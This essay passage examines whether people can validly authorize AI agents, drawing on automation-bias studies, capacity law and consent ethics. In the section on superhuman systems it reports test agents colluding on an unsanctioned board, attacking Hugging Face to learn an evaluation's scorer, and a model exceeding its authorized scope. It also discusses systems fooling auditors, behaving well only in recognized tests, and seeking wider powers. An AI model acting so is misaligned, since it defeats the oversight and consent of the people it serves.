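The threshold keeps doctors and courts from taking decisions away from healthy people who merely reason badly. But it is hard to defend as equal treatment, because the two directors reason equally badly about the same fact and only the one with an illness can have the decision taken away. It can also be difficult to show that the illness is causing the bad reasoning. If the manic director was just as sure of herself last year, when she was well, her mania may not be why she dismisses the duplicates.

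### Testing only what a person can do

Under a purely functional test, capacity depends only on what the person can do, regardless of the cause. Neither part of Ontario's test mentions illness, although the majority in *Starson* tied incapacity to the patient's mental disorder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes wide agreement that a diagnosis is not enough to establish incapacity, but this leaves open whether one is necessary.

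If abilities are what matter, also requiring a diagnosis seems arbitrary. But a functional assessor still has to distinguish people who can't use a fact from people who can but don't. The healthy director doesn't use the fact about the duplicates, and to find her incapable, the assessor would have to show that she can't. Experiments on bias help somewhat, because they show how much people's behavior changes with their circumstances.

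### When the AI's advice is wrong

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes earlier research on aviation, medicine and the military, which defined complacency as a tendency to rely on automated advice and automation bias as a tendency to adopt it without checking independently. That research explained both as problems in how people allocate their attention. If that is right, automation bias looks more like a failure to use an ability than a lack of one, since people who didn't check the advice could often have done so.

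*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received them with errors the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

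Doctors given the unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the errors lowered scores by 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This average covers all six cases, so the drop on the three altered ones was presumably about twice as large. The course clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether it helped.

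Even so, the doctors didn't always follow the advice. Those who received the planted errors ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the doctors given errors were still right in about 62% of the altered ones. Some of them may not have looked at the advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined when doctors defer to an AI system. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them the AI's answers with its cited sources and let them change their own answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the cases where the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right.

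| | Physician thought a citation supported the AI | Physician thought no citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Overall, physicians kept their own correct answer in 64.6% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Chanda and colleagues therefore call the reliance discriminating, since pure automation bias would have brought that figure close to zero. The difference between 92.0% and 34.8% is striking, but it comes from only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged whether the citations supported the AI, so those who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support.

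Pathologists seem to have done better in the crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). They lost accuracy after seeing an AI's prediction in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), but the AI was wrong in only 120, so they had few errors to accept. The researchers counted 12 cases in which adopting an AI error did harm, which would be 10% of the AI's errors. Automation bias does less damage when the AI is rarely wrong, but less damage doesn't mean that people are checking the AI's predictions.

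Better information can also reduce the damage. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case based on the average of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Some physicians may have moved their trust from ChatGPT to the traffic light rather than reasoned better. But English law counts what a person can do with help, and the traffic light is a modest form of help.

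### Overrating oneself

The healthy director misjudges herself more than the agent, because she overrates how well she checks its work. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) measured a similar error in 246 people in the United States, who solved 20 logic problems from the law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Participants averaged about 13 correct answers, three more than a comparison sample from earlier research that had worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four points.

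A second study, with 452 people and a comparison group without AI, found the same pattern even though participants were offered extra money for estimating their scores accurately. People who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their performance less accurately. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from a Finnish research institute, suggests a reason. Most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and often pasted in the problem and accepted the answer, which gave them little chance to notice errors.

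Executives are also prone to cognitive biases. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, showed nearly 300 managers and executives recent share prices for the chipmaker Nvidia and asked them to forecast the price a month later. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, and the other half discussed the stock with their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and confident and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked with peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

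The finding about accuracy is weaker than it sounds because everyone forecast the same stock. If Nvidia had soared that month, the optimists' forecasts would have been more accurate. The rise in confidence is more relevant to capacity because it doesn't depend on what the market did. But the experiment compares using ChatGPT with talking to colleagues, so part of the difference may be because colleagues made people more careful.

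People also overestimate how much time AI saves them. Across three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants in total, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people expected AI to save an average of 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved 7.5. They also used AI more often than they had predicted. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a closely related study of 1,237 people, found that participants were good at predicting how long they would take on their own but underestimated how long they would take with AI. Using AI didn't make them faster, but it made the work feel easier, which may be why they thought it saved time.

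Experienced people also make this mistake. Salerno and colleagues cite a trial by the research organization METR in which early-2025 AI tools slowed down experienced software developers on code they knew well, though the developers believed the tools had made them more productive. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is poor evidence about current products. The developers' misjudgment is more relevant, because a principal who can't tell whether an agent saves her time may keep renewing its authority for a benefit that doesn't exist.

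Some people trust AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews research on confidence and AI, including a study of 249 people in which those who overrated their own competence tended to rely too little on AI. An overconfident principal might therefore refuse a useful agent, or approve it and then overrule it when it is right. Koch warns that the direct evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks, mostly logic problems, mathematics tutoring and surveys of office workers.

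These experiments measured how people judged answers, scores, share prices and time. None of them asked anyone to give an agent lasting authority over money or files. Such judgments play a part in authorizing an agent, but a bad guess about a logic test doesn't show that someone can't decide whether to let an agent pay her bills.

### Equal failures, different people

The argument for treating bias as incapacity starts from the purpose of the test. Society takes a decision away from the man who denies that he is manic because he can't use a relevant fact and may be badly hurt as a result. If the healthy director can't use the fact about the duplicates, she is in the same position. Her firm loses the same money whether the cause is mania or vanity, and a diagnosis doesn't change whether she can use the fact. Anyone who rejects the diagnostic threshold as unfair to people with mental illness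 seems committed to accepting that bias can amount to incapacity.

The word "can't" is the weak point, because most of the biased people in these experiments could use the relevant facts under slightly different conditions. The physicians who gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support the AI came from the same group that almost always resisted the AI when no citation seemed to support it. A traffic light or a conversation with colleagues was enough to improve other people's judgments. Delusions are usually much harder to change, which is why Grisso and Appelbaum's hypothetical questions could distinguish patients who held a belief rigidly from those who would reconsider it.

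This reply is limited because the trials report average improvements, which can hide people who didn't improve at all. General education also appears to help little, since trained physicians still accepted planted errors and people who knew more about AI assessed themselves less accurately. It would therefore be more useful for an assessor to add ten fake duplicates to the healthy director's invoices next month and show her how many she approved. The assessor shouldn't assume that a lecture on automation bias is enough to correct hers.

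Suppose she approves seven of them and says that she would have caught real ones. The firm repeats the exercise three times, with much the same results, and she gives the same answer each time. She now resembles the manic director, and a purely functional test might find both incapable. English law would still treat her as capable, because nothing is wrong with her mind or brain.

The diagnostic threshold is easier to defend here as a filter than as a claim that illness is special. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one healthy principal in 1,000 is truly unable to use such a fact, and that assessors mistake 2% of the merely stubborn for the unable. Testing 1,000 healthy people would then produce one correct finding of incapacity and about 20 mistaken ones. If 200 out of 1,000 people with a relevant impairment were unable, the same error rate would produce 200 correct findings and 16 mistaken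 ones. The law therefore has a reason to look for incapacity mainly among people with an impairment, even if a few healthy people are no better at using the facts. (The calculation assumes that assessors catch everyone who is truly unable, which is generous.)

A looser standard, on which any serious bias counts as incapacity, would be much worse. In a study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants at every level of ability overestimated their scores on average, and the same person can be careful in the morning and credulous by evening. If that kind of overestimation proved incapacity, nearly everyone would fail a capacity test, and no credible test allows that result. Another decision-maker would then have to take over, presumably a healthy adult with the same biases or an AI system.

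### Safeguards without a finding of incapacity

One can hold that cognitive bias makes decisions worse and justifies precautions without treating it as incapacity, so the decision stays with the person. Law and business already take this approach. Many consumers have two weeks to cancel online purchases, although they aren't considered to lack capacity. A firm can require two signatures on large payments without implying that its finance director is incapable of making decisions.

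The experiments suggest some useful precautions. Principals could write down their own estimate of an agent's error rate before the agent or its vendor supplies one, and discuss a large authorization with colleagues who haven't consulted the same chatbot. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites several methods that help people evaluate AI advice more critically, such as prompting them to reason for themselves. It also found that learners left less of the thinking to the AI when they were given feedback on their own AI use. The fake duplicates would give the director such feedback.

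Precautions that ask people again may achieve little, as with the "ask" rules in Yan's experiment. A limit on the size of each payment, or a rule that holds any second payment of the same amount to the same supplier, is a better safeguard against automation bias because it works even when the director isn't paying attention.

If the firm bars the director from authorizing payment agents until she catches nine out of ten planted duplicates, she loses that decision, just as she would if she were found to lack capacity. But the firm gave her the power to authorize agents and can attach conditions to it. The conditions apply to anyone who holds the job, and they involve no judgment of her mental capacity that could affect whether she may manage her own savings. The same is true for an official who authorizes an agent to decide benefit claims.

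Private users have a stronger claim to be left alone. A cooling-off period or a default spending cap seems acceptable if users can raise the cap after reading a plain warning. If a healthy man understands that he is bad at catching his agent's mistakes, removes the cap anyway and loses $3,000, he has been unwise with his own money. A cap that nobody may raise would override the choices of capable people, so it would need some other justification, such as preventing harm to third parties.

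The main weakness of the middle position is that it only limits how much is lost by the rare healthy person who really can't use the fact. That weakness seems acceptable, because an assessor would have to misjudge many capable people to find her.

### Bias that the product causes

A product can also cause the principal's bias or make it worse. Koch describes an experiment with 301 participants in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment, people's confidence in their *own* judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and stayed higher after the AI was gone. Parra-Moyano and his colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's authoritative voice and level of detail made the executives more confident.

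The legal concept of undue influence might fit better than incapacity. It lets a court set aside a contract or gift that someone obtained by abusing their influence over another person. For example, a carer might persuade an elderly man in this way to sign over his house. The man may have full capacity, but he did not choose freely, so a court can undo the transaction without declaring him unable to run his own affairs.

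A bias that a product causes would be undue influence only if the product did something that a fair adviser wouldn't. A long explanation may make users more confident than they should be, but users often ask for one, and a vendor who supplies it hasn't obviously abused anything. Confident salespeople and thick brochures have the same effect, and courts don't cancel every purchase they influence.

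A vendor might test two setup screens for its payment agent, the second of which opens with a page of fluent reassurance. Users do equally well on a quiz about the risks whichever screen they see, but twice as many grant the agent unlimited access to their accounts after seeing the second. The vendor keeps the second screen because it earns more from users who grant more access. It knowingly profits from reassurance that changes people's decisions without improving their understanding, which makes this case much closer to the carer example than to the brochure example.

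An agent that recommends wider powers for itself raises the same concern, even if nobody designed it to persuade. Its user may have come to trust it over months of competent work, much as a client trusts a solicitor. In English law, if one person trusts another in that way and then enters a transaction that is hard to explain by ordinary motives, a court may presume undue influence unless the trusted party shows that the choice was free, usually by showing that the person received independent advice. A vendor could meet a similar burden by having its agent refer requests for wider powers to a human adviser with no stake in the answer, or by preventing the agent from making them.

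Whether courts would extend the doctrine to software is uncertain. It developed around relationships between people, and an agent has no interests of its own in the way a person does, so a court would have to look at the vendor's interests. The vendor may also not know what its agent told a particular user. Consumer law on misleading or aggressive selling might be more practical, because it concerns what a business did to its customers and doesn't require a relationship of trust.

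Either route would help the private user more than the finance director. Courts generally expect companies to look after themselves, and her firm could have hired someone to check the vendor's claims. Setting aside the authorization also might not release the firm from contracts the agent had already signed with honest suppliers.

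## Whether anyone can appreciate what a superhuman system will do

Someone could have explained the undo button to the retired teacher, or shown the finance director how many duplicates she missed. But an AI system might be so much more able than its principal that no explanation would let her foresee what it will do. One could conclude that nobody can validly authorize such a system:

1. To authorize a system validly, a principal must appreciate the consequences of doing so.
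2. A system far more able than she is will choose actions that she can't foresee.
3. If she can't foresee its actions, she can't appreciate their consequences.
4. So she can't validly authorize it, and neither can anyone else.

Suppose the chair of a pension fund wants a superhuman system, one much better than any person at the work she gives it, to manage the fund for ten years. She tells it to raise returns and stay within the law. If the argument is sound, her authorization is invalid no matter how careful she is.

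### Which consequences count

The first premise overstates the law. The Ontario and English statutes cover only reasonably foreseeable consequences, and under *JB* an assessor can't expect more foresight from the chair than from other people of full capacity. If nobody could have foreseen that the system would buy up half the world's lithium, she doesn't fail the capacity test for not foreseeing it.

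Even a demanding ethical standard for consent doesn't require people to foresee every outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent typically counts as sufficiently informed when a capable patient has received full disclosure and fully understands it. Few patients meet that standard, but it only requires them to understand what the doctor disclosed, not to know on the day of an operation whether the scar will ache in ten years.

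This reply would make a system that baffled everybody the easiest one to authorize. If unforeseeable consequences don't count, then the less anyone can foresee about a system, the less the chair has to understand. The sensible fix is to ask the chair to understand that nobody knows what the system will do, as the assessor asked of the retired teacher.

### Predicting the result without the moves

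The third premise fails in chess. An amateur can't predict a top chess engine's moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can predict that she will lose. Similarly, the chair might say that the fund will grow, even though she has no idea what the system will buy.

The amateur has some advantages over the chair. She knows that the engine aims to win, because its programmers built it to win and a huge number of games bear this out. She also knows that its moves can't affect anything outside the game. Knowing the engine's aim lets her predict who will win but not how many pawns will be left, and that is enough because she cares only about the result. The members of a pension fund, however, may mind a great deal if the system doubles their money by buying care homes and legally cutting the night staff.

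A bigger difficulty is that the chair may not know the system's aim. She knows what she asked for, but training may have given the system a slightly different aim, and a good record won't necessarily reveal this. A system that aims for high returns and one that aims for high *reported* returns might behave identically for years, as long as the auditors could catch a false report. They would behave differently once they could fool the auditors, which a superhuman system might be able to do. The chess reply therefore works well for an intent-aligned system, but the chair and her staff may be unable to check whether they have one.

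### What the developers could foresee

AI companies and the organizations that test their systems know far more about agents than a pension fund does. Their experience is with systems that people can still partly follow, so it is only indirect evidence about superhuman ones. But if these experts are often surprised by what agents do, the fund's chair can hardly expect to predict it better.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. It also described its June figures for a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust, and it seems to have published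 none for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September. So a principal about to give one of these models a month's work can't look up how often it succeeds at work of that length. Longer tasks could fill this gap in the tests, and the gap doesn't prove that the models are unpredictable.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This attack is harder to blame on a lack of testing, because it happened during a test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on July 20, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

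METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This weakens the chess reply, because OpenAI was better placed than any customer to know what its agents were aiming at, and it evidently didn't expect that aim. Still, researchers have known for years that AI systems sometimes try to raise their score instead of doing the task. OpenAI could therefore have expected some attempt to game the test, though it couldn't have predicted that the agents would attack Hugging Face.

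This kind of general foresight can be enough for a decision. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI couldn't have listed what the model would do for millions of customers, but it could foresee overreach.

Developers may also be coming to understand their systems less well. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. No newer figure seems to have appeared by early October. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, people still supervise the work, and the figure doesn't measure how well they understand the result. But if the share keeps rising, the engineers who would have to explain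 a future system to the pension fund will have made fewer of the decisions behind it, and may end up asking Claude to explain them.

### Authorizing a system while admitting ignorance

The chair could admit that she doesn't know what the system will do and authorize it anyway, much as patients join trials of new drugs. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, compare two such trials. In both, the researcher discloses two risks and adds that there may be unknown ones. The first researcher knows of only those two risks, but the second is hiding a third. Participants in both trials understand the same amount, yet only those in the first give valid consent. The withholding, rather than the participants' ignorance, must therefore be what invalidates consent in the second trial.

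The philosopher Daniel Villiger goes further. *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (Fyfe and Lanphier, 2025) summarizes his argument that consent can be valid even when the ignorance can't be reduced, as with treatments that may change a patient in ways she can't fully anticipate. If that is right, nobody needs to predict what the superhuman system will do before authorizing it, provided the vendor hides nothing and the chair appreciates how little anyone knows.

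It is easy to say "nobody can predict this," so her plans are better evidence of whether she appreciates it. She probably hasn't taken it in if she hands over the whole fund with no date for a review, but she probably has if she starts with 2% of the fund and keeps the rest with her existing managers.

The comparison with drug trials also has a weakness. A warning about unknown risks is informative in a drug trial because a new drug acts on one body at a time, doctors have seen many drugs go wrong, and someone can stop the trial. The unknown risks of a superhuman system might include anything from a bad quarter to permanently losing control of the fund.

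The chair might try to estimate the odds from the record of weaker systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a problem that the philosopher Sarah Moss raised for this kind of inference. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one doesn't know that she has a 50% chance of a miraculous experience, because she may belong to the second group. Similarly, if 95% of funds run by ordinary AI systems had done well, the chair couldn't put her chances at 95%, because superhuman systems may behave differently. Without odds, she has to decide based on how much the fund could afford to lose, which only helps if something limits the loss.

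### Trust in place of prediction

The chair probably can't predict what her human fund managers will buy either, but she trusts them. *Trustworthiness as information* (2023) argues that delegation often rests on trust, and that someone's trustworthiness can therefore satisfy the requirement to understand what one consents to. Deciding whom to trust may also take less ability than making the decision oneself, as when a patient appoints a proxy.

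The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who has written a book about trust in medicine, doesn't let trust replace information. In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill (2003) argues that consent matters because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. To have that assurance, patients need to be able to get more information whenever they want it and to withdraw their consent where possible. A patient who reads one leaflet and asks for nothing more has judged that the leaflet was enough, and nobody has deceived her.

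O'Neill also explains why an authorization doesn't cover everything that follows from it. A person who agrees to an act under one description hasn't necessarily agreed to its consequences, or even to the same act under another description. At Alder Hey Hospital in England, some parents who had consented to the removal of tissue objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. Organs are made of tissue, but she thinks the parents were logically right. By the same logic, the chair can validly authorize the system to seek higher returns without consenting to leave care homes with no night staff, even if that is how the system raises returns.

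A vendor could meet O'Neill's two conditions without being able to predict what its system will do, so they are more promising than requiring foresight. But they become harder to meet as the system becomes more capable. The chair can keep asking for more detail, but eventually no human could follow a true answer. And she can't usefully withdraw if the system has tied up the fund's money in 30-year contracts, or if nobody else understands what the fund now owns.

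Trust also needs some basis. A patient can trust a surgeon because the surgeon has a license, a record and a career to lose. The chair would have the vendor's word and whatever tests exist, and a superhuman system might behave well in the tests because it recognizes them. She has more reason to trust the vendor than the system, because she can sue the vendor, but the vendor may be no better than she is at foreseeing what its system will do.

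None of this helps much when an official authorizes a system for a whole city. O'Neill points out that informed consent is useless for choosing public health policies, because water purity can't vary with each resident's wishes. If an official puts a superhuman system in charge of the water supply, its decisions affect all the residents, whether or not they trust it.

### How little a person might need to understand

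People who join clinical trials often misunderstand them. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of American cancer patients in trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment had been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. The philosopher Tom Dougherty, quoted by the University at Buffalo, points out that if patients must understand what doctors disclose, malpractice is widespread.

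Millum and Bromwich avoid this conclusion by separating what a researcher must disclose from what a participant must understand. The researcher has to disclose anything she knows that seems relevant and that the participant would reasonably expect to hear. The participant only has to understand that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be consenting to. He doesn't have to understand the study's risks or purpose, just as a man can lend his car for an hour without knowing why the borrower needs it.

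The chair knows that she is signing and that she could refuse. To authorize something on this view, she must also understand what she is consenting to, which for Millum and Bromwich means understanding exactly what the other party will now be permitted to do. They consider a request to "do something to your body" very general, and permission to do "whatever raises returns" is hardly more specific.

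A list of powers would be better. For example, the system may trade listed shares but may not borrow money or vote on the fund's behalf. The chair still couldn't predict a single trade, but she would know what she had permitted. So the minimal view is compatible with authorizing a superhuman system to exercise specified powers, but much less compatible with telling it to do whatever it thinks best.

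Even if the chair lists the system's powers, she may permit more than she realizes. In another of Millum and Bromwich's examples, a patient who lets a nurse draw blood hasn't agreed to lose two pints, because both know what "drawing blood" normally involves. The chair and a superhuman system might not share an understanding of what trading normally involves. The system could find a way to bankrupt a supplier using only ordinary share purchases, and she would struggle to say whether she had permitted that.

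Millum and Bromwich recognize that the minimal view also gives less protection than it seems to. They describe Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a risky trial of a brain implant. He may understand enough to give valid consent, but they think it would be wrong to enroll him, because researchers also have a duty to promote good decisions, and that duty is stricter when a participant has more at stake. A vendor that relied on the minimal view would need to accept a similar duty towards its customers. Consent also waives only a person's own rights, so the man in the example could consent to lending his car, but the chair is making a decision about other people's pensions.

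### Choosing without being able to imagine the outcome

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a person with one chance to become a vampire. Her friends have all done it and love it, but they tell her she can't know what it is like until she is one. Their advice is also suspect, because they now have vampires' preferences. Paul thinks some real choices are similar, such as whether to have a first child. People can learn what the experience is like only by having it, and it may change what they want. Since they can't compare the two lives in advance, she suggests they choose based on whether they want to discover who they will become.

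The chair's ignorance is different. A person who became a vampire would learn what a vampire's life is like, but the chair could use the system for ten years and still not know what it will do in the eleventh. She also doesn't need to know how higher returns will feel. Paul accepts that people can decide on impersonal facts, and objects only that this is an unsatisfying way to make deeply personal choices, which running a pension fund isn't supposed to involve.

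Paul's account fits a private user much better. Suppose a man is deciding whether to let a superhuman system choose his job, home and friends. After a year he may be delighted with the person he has become, and so may the friends who recommended the system. But if the system has changed what they all want, their delight is weak evidence that he should agree to it now.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to Paul from Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa. If everyone who looks into a mystery box has a positive experience that they can't describe, it seems rational to look. Paul answers that someone who looks for this reason isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience is like, and that relying on other people's values makes a choice less authentically one's own. That loss seems minor if the testimony is good. But no such testimony exists yet for a superhuman system,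 and by the time it does, the people giving it may have changed in the same way as the vampires.

In another of Paul's examples, someone who has never tasted durian, a Southeast Asian fruit, considers having it for breakfast. Choosing it for the sake of discovery is harmless. Discovery may even be a defensible reason for the man with the new friends, if he can stop whenever he likes. But the chair can't justify her decision to 40,000 pensioners by saying she wanted to see what would happen.

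### A test that everyone fails

Even if all these replies to the argument failed, it would be odd to say that the chair lacks capacity. Schwan's *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters* cites an analysis in which 2.8% of healthy elderly adults lacked capacity, compared with 20% of patients with mild cognitive impairment and 68% of patients with learning disabilities. Schwan points out that the thresholds behind such figures can't be very low or very high. If everyone in every group lacked capacity, assessing it would not help us decide whose choices to respect.

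This objection appeals to inclusivity, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's name for the requirement that most ordinary adults count as capable. Inclusivity alone doesn't refute the argument, though, because it allows for an unusual decision that everyone lacks the capacity to make. A person might be unable to authorize a superhuman system but able to make every other decision in her life.

If the chair were found to lack capacity, the decision would pass to somebody else. The more serious problem is that the chair's deputy, like the teacher's daughter, couldn't predict the system any better than the chair could, and neither could a judge.

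If it is wrong for anyone to give a superhuman system open-ended powers, the remedy is a rule against it. Consent already has such limits. O'Neill notes that people may judge unnecessarily risky treatment unacceptable even when the patient has given informed consent. A rule about superhuman systems would need its own justification, such as the danger to the pensioners, but it wouldn't have to treat every adult as mentally incapable.

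A more modest test could still distinguish between principals. One chair might say that the system will certainly do what is best for the members because it is cleverer than any fund manager. She has confused its ability with its aims. If she still can't grasp the difference after several good explanations, she may lack the capacity to authorize it, though in England only if an impairment is the cause. Another chair might say that she can't tell what the system will do and doubts the vendor can either, so she will give it 2% of the fund, a short list of powers and an end date. She can't predict its trades any better than the first chair can, but she appreciates her situation about as well as anyone could.

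## Capacity to appoint a proxy and capacity to make the decision itself

A woman with Alzheimer's disease may be unable to compare two treatments for her heart but still able to say that her daughter should choose between them. Comparing the treatments requires her to take in facts she first heard this morning and remember them while she weighs them, whereas choosing her daughter mostly requires facts she has known for forty years. She also has to understand what it means for someone else to decide for her, but that idea is fairly simple and stays the same whatever the treatment.

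If appointing an AI agent were equally easy, many people who can't assess an agent's decisions could still validly authorize it to make them.

### How many people can appoint but not decide

Kim, Karlawish and colleagues (2011), in *Preservation of the Capacity to Appoint a Proxy Decision Maker*, interviewed 188 people with Alzheimer's disease about two hypothetical clinical trials and about appointing a proxy to make decisions about research. One trial tested a new drug, and the other, riskier trial tested cell implants that required neurosurgery, with a sham procedure for comparison. Five experienced psychiatrists independently watched videos of the interviews and judged whether each person had the capacity to make each decision. The table combines the study's results with figures from MDedge's *Have the conversation early*, a report on a talk by Kim.

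| | Drug trial | Neurosurgical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Capable of consenting | 82 of 188 (43.6%) | 31 of 188 (16.5%) |
| Incapable of consenting | 106 | 157 |
| Incapable of consenting but able to appoint a proxy | 40 of 106 (37.7%) | 86 of 157 (54.8%) |

The last percentage is higher for the neurosurgical trial, probably because more people with mild impairments were unable to consent to it. Both percentages support the idea that people can lose the ability to decide before they lose the ability to appoint a proxy. But 66 of the 106 people who couldn't consent to the drug trial couldn't appoint a proxy either.

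Kim and colleagues designed the proxy interview themselves, probably following three criteria that Kim and Appelbaum proposed in 2006. *Reconsidering Capacity to Appoint a Healthcare Proxy* (Appel, 2022) summarizes these criteria. First, the person must understand the key issues about research after a full explanation and apply them to herself. Second, she must say whether she would appoint a proxy, and name one. Third, she must explain why she chose that person. Appel considers this a relatively high bar, which might explain why so many people failed.

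The totals also imply that at least five people could consent to the drug trial but couldn't appoint a proxy. Of the people who couldn't consent to the neurosurgical trial, 71 couldn't appoint a proxy, but only 66 people in the whole study could neither appoint one nor consent to the drug trial. So appointing a proxy isn't always the easier task. These may have been borderline cases, though, since the psychiatrists often disagreed. Of the 186 people, 31 counted as capable of consenting to the neurosurgical trial overall, but only 7 were judged capable by all five psychiatrists.

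### What the law expects of the person appointing

The English High Court took a similar view in 1988 in *Re K (Enduring Powers of Attorney), In re F*. An enduring power of attorney lets someone manage another person's property even after that person loses capacity. The Court of Protection had refused to register one because the donor, the person who granted it, was incapable of managing her own affairs when she signed it. The High Court allowed the appeal, holding that the donor had to understand the nature and effect of the power, with an explanation if necessary, but didn't have to be able to manage her affairs herself.

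Understanding the "nature and effect" of a power of attorney can be read narrowly or broadly. In *Ranclaud v Cabban*, an Australian case quoted in Legal Consolidated's *Were you of sound mind when you signed your Power of Attorney?*, Justice Young held that a donor granting a general power must also understand what sort of things the attorney could do without consulting her again. BN Law's *Lambourne v Marrable* describes a Queensland case in which the applicants went further, arguing that a donor with complex finances needs a proportionately greater understanding of them to grant a power over them, but they lost the case (Queensland Judgments, 2023).

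Appel found no American jurisdiction that requires as much ability to appoint a healthcare proxy as to make medical decisions. Vermont requires a basic understanding of what it means to have another person make decisions, and of who would be appropriate. Utah tells assessors to consider whether the choice fits the person's past relationships or, if it doesn't, whether there is a reasonable justification. This is a sensible check when a patient suddenly prefers a new neighbor to her husband of fifty years, but it would be of little use for an AI agent she installed last week, because there is no past relationship to examine.

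### What makes a relative easier to choose

Proxies are usually relatives. In the Italian study *How Are the Interests of Incapacitated Research Participants Protected through Legislation?*, judges appointed proxies for 55 people with dementia, and every proxy was a family member. *Rapid review of decision-making for place of care and death* mentions research in which minority ethnic patients said "my family will do right by me", and suggests that such trust may continue even as capacity fluctuates.

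A mother has had years, many of them before she became ill, to see how her daughter handles money, illness and family arguments. Because they have shared a life, the daughter knows much of what her mother cares about and will have to live with some of the consequences of what she decides for her. The daughter's likely failures are also easy to imagine because her motives are ordinary human ones, and most people know that a relative can be greedy, exhausted or unable to let go.

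Human proxies are far from reliable. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek et al., 2025) cites research in which proxies misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases. *Tierney v Dijkstra* (2023), a decision of the District Court of New Zealand, describes a man over 90 who signed a document that essentially gave his son the power to drain his bank account, which the son then did. But a person can have the capacity to appoint a proxy even if the proxy is untrustworthy. She has to understand roughly what could go wrong, and people have long known that a son might take his father's money.

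Many people would also let a relative overrule them. Kim's slides for a talk, *Research Involving Adults With Impaired Decision-Making Capacity*, report on 168 members of the American public who had spent a day discussing dementia research. Depending on the type of study, 72% to 77% would give a family member at least some leeway to override their preference about taking part. Such leeway is easier to justify for a relative whose judgment they know than for a stranger or a new piece of software.

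### Which of these a person has with an AI agent

An AI agent that has read ten years of a woman's email may be better than her son at predicting what she would like, but she has seen only its messages and finished tasks. The vendor may also replace the underlying model while keeping the same name and voice. Human proxies can change too. As *Competency to Decide for Another* (2020) points out, someone who was competent when the power of attorney was drawn up may be impaired by the time it is needed, and spouses commonly appoint each other. But a wife has some idea of what failing memory would look like in her husband, and she may lack even that for a bad model update.

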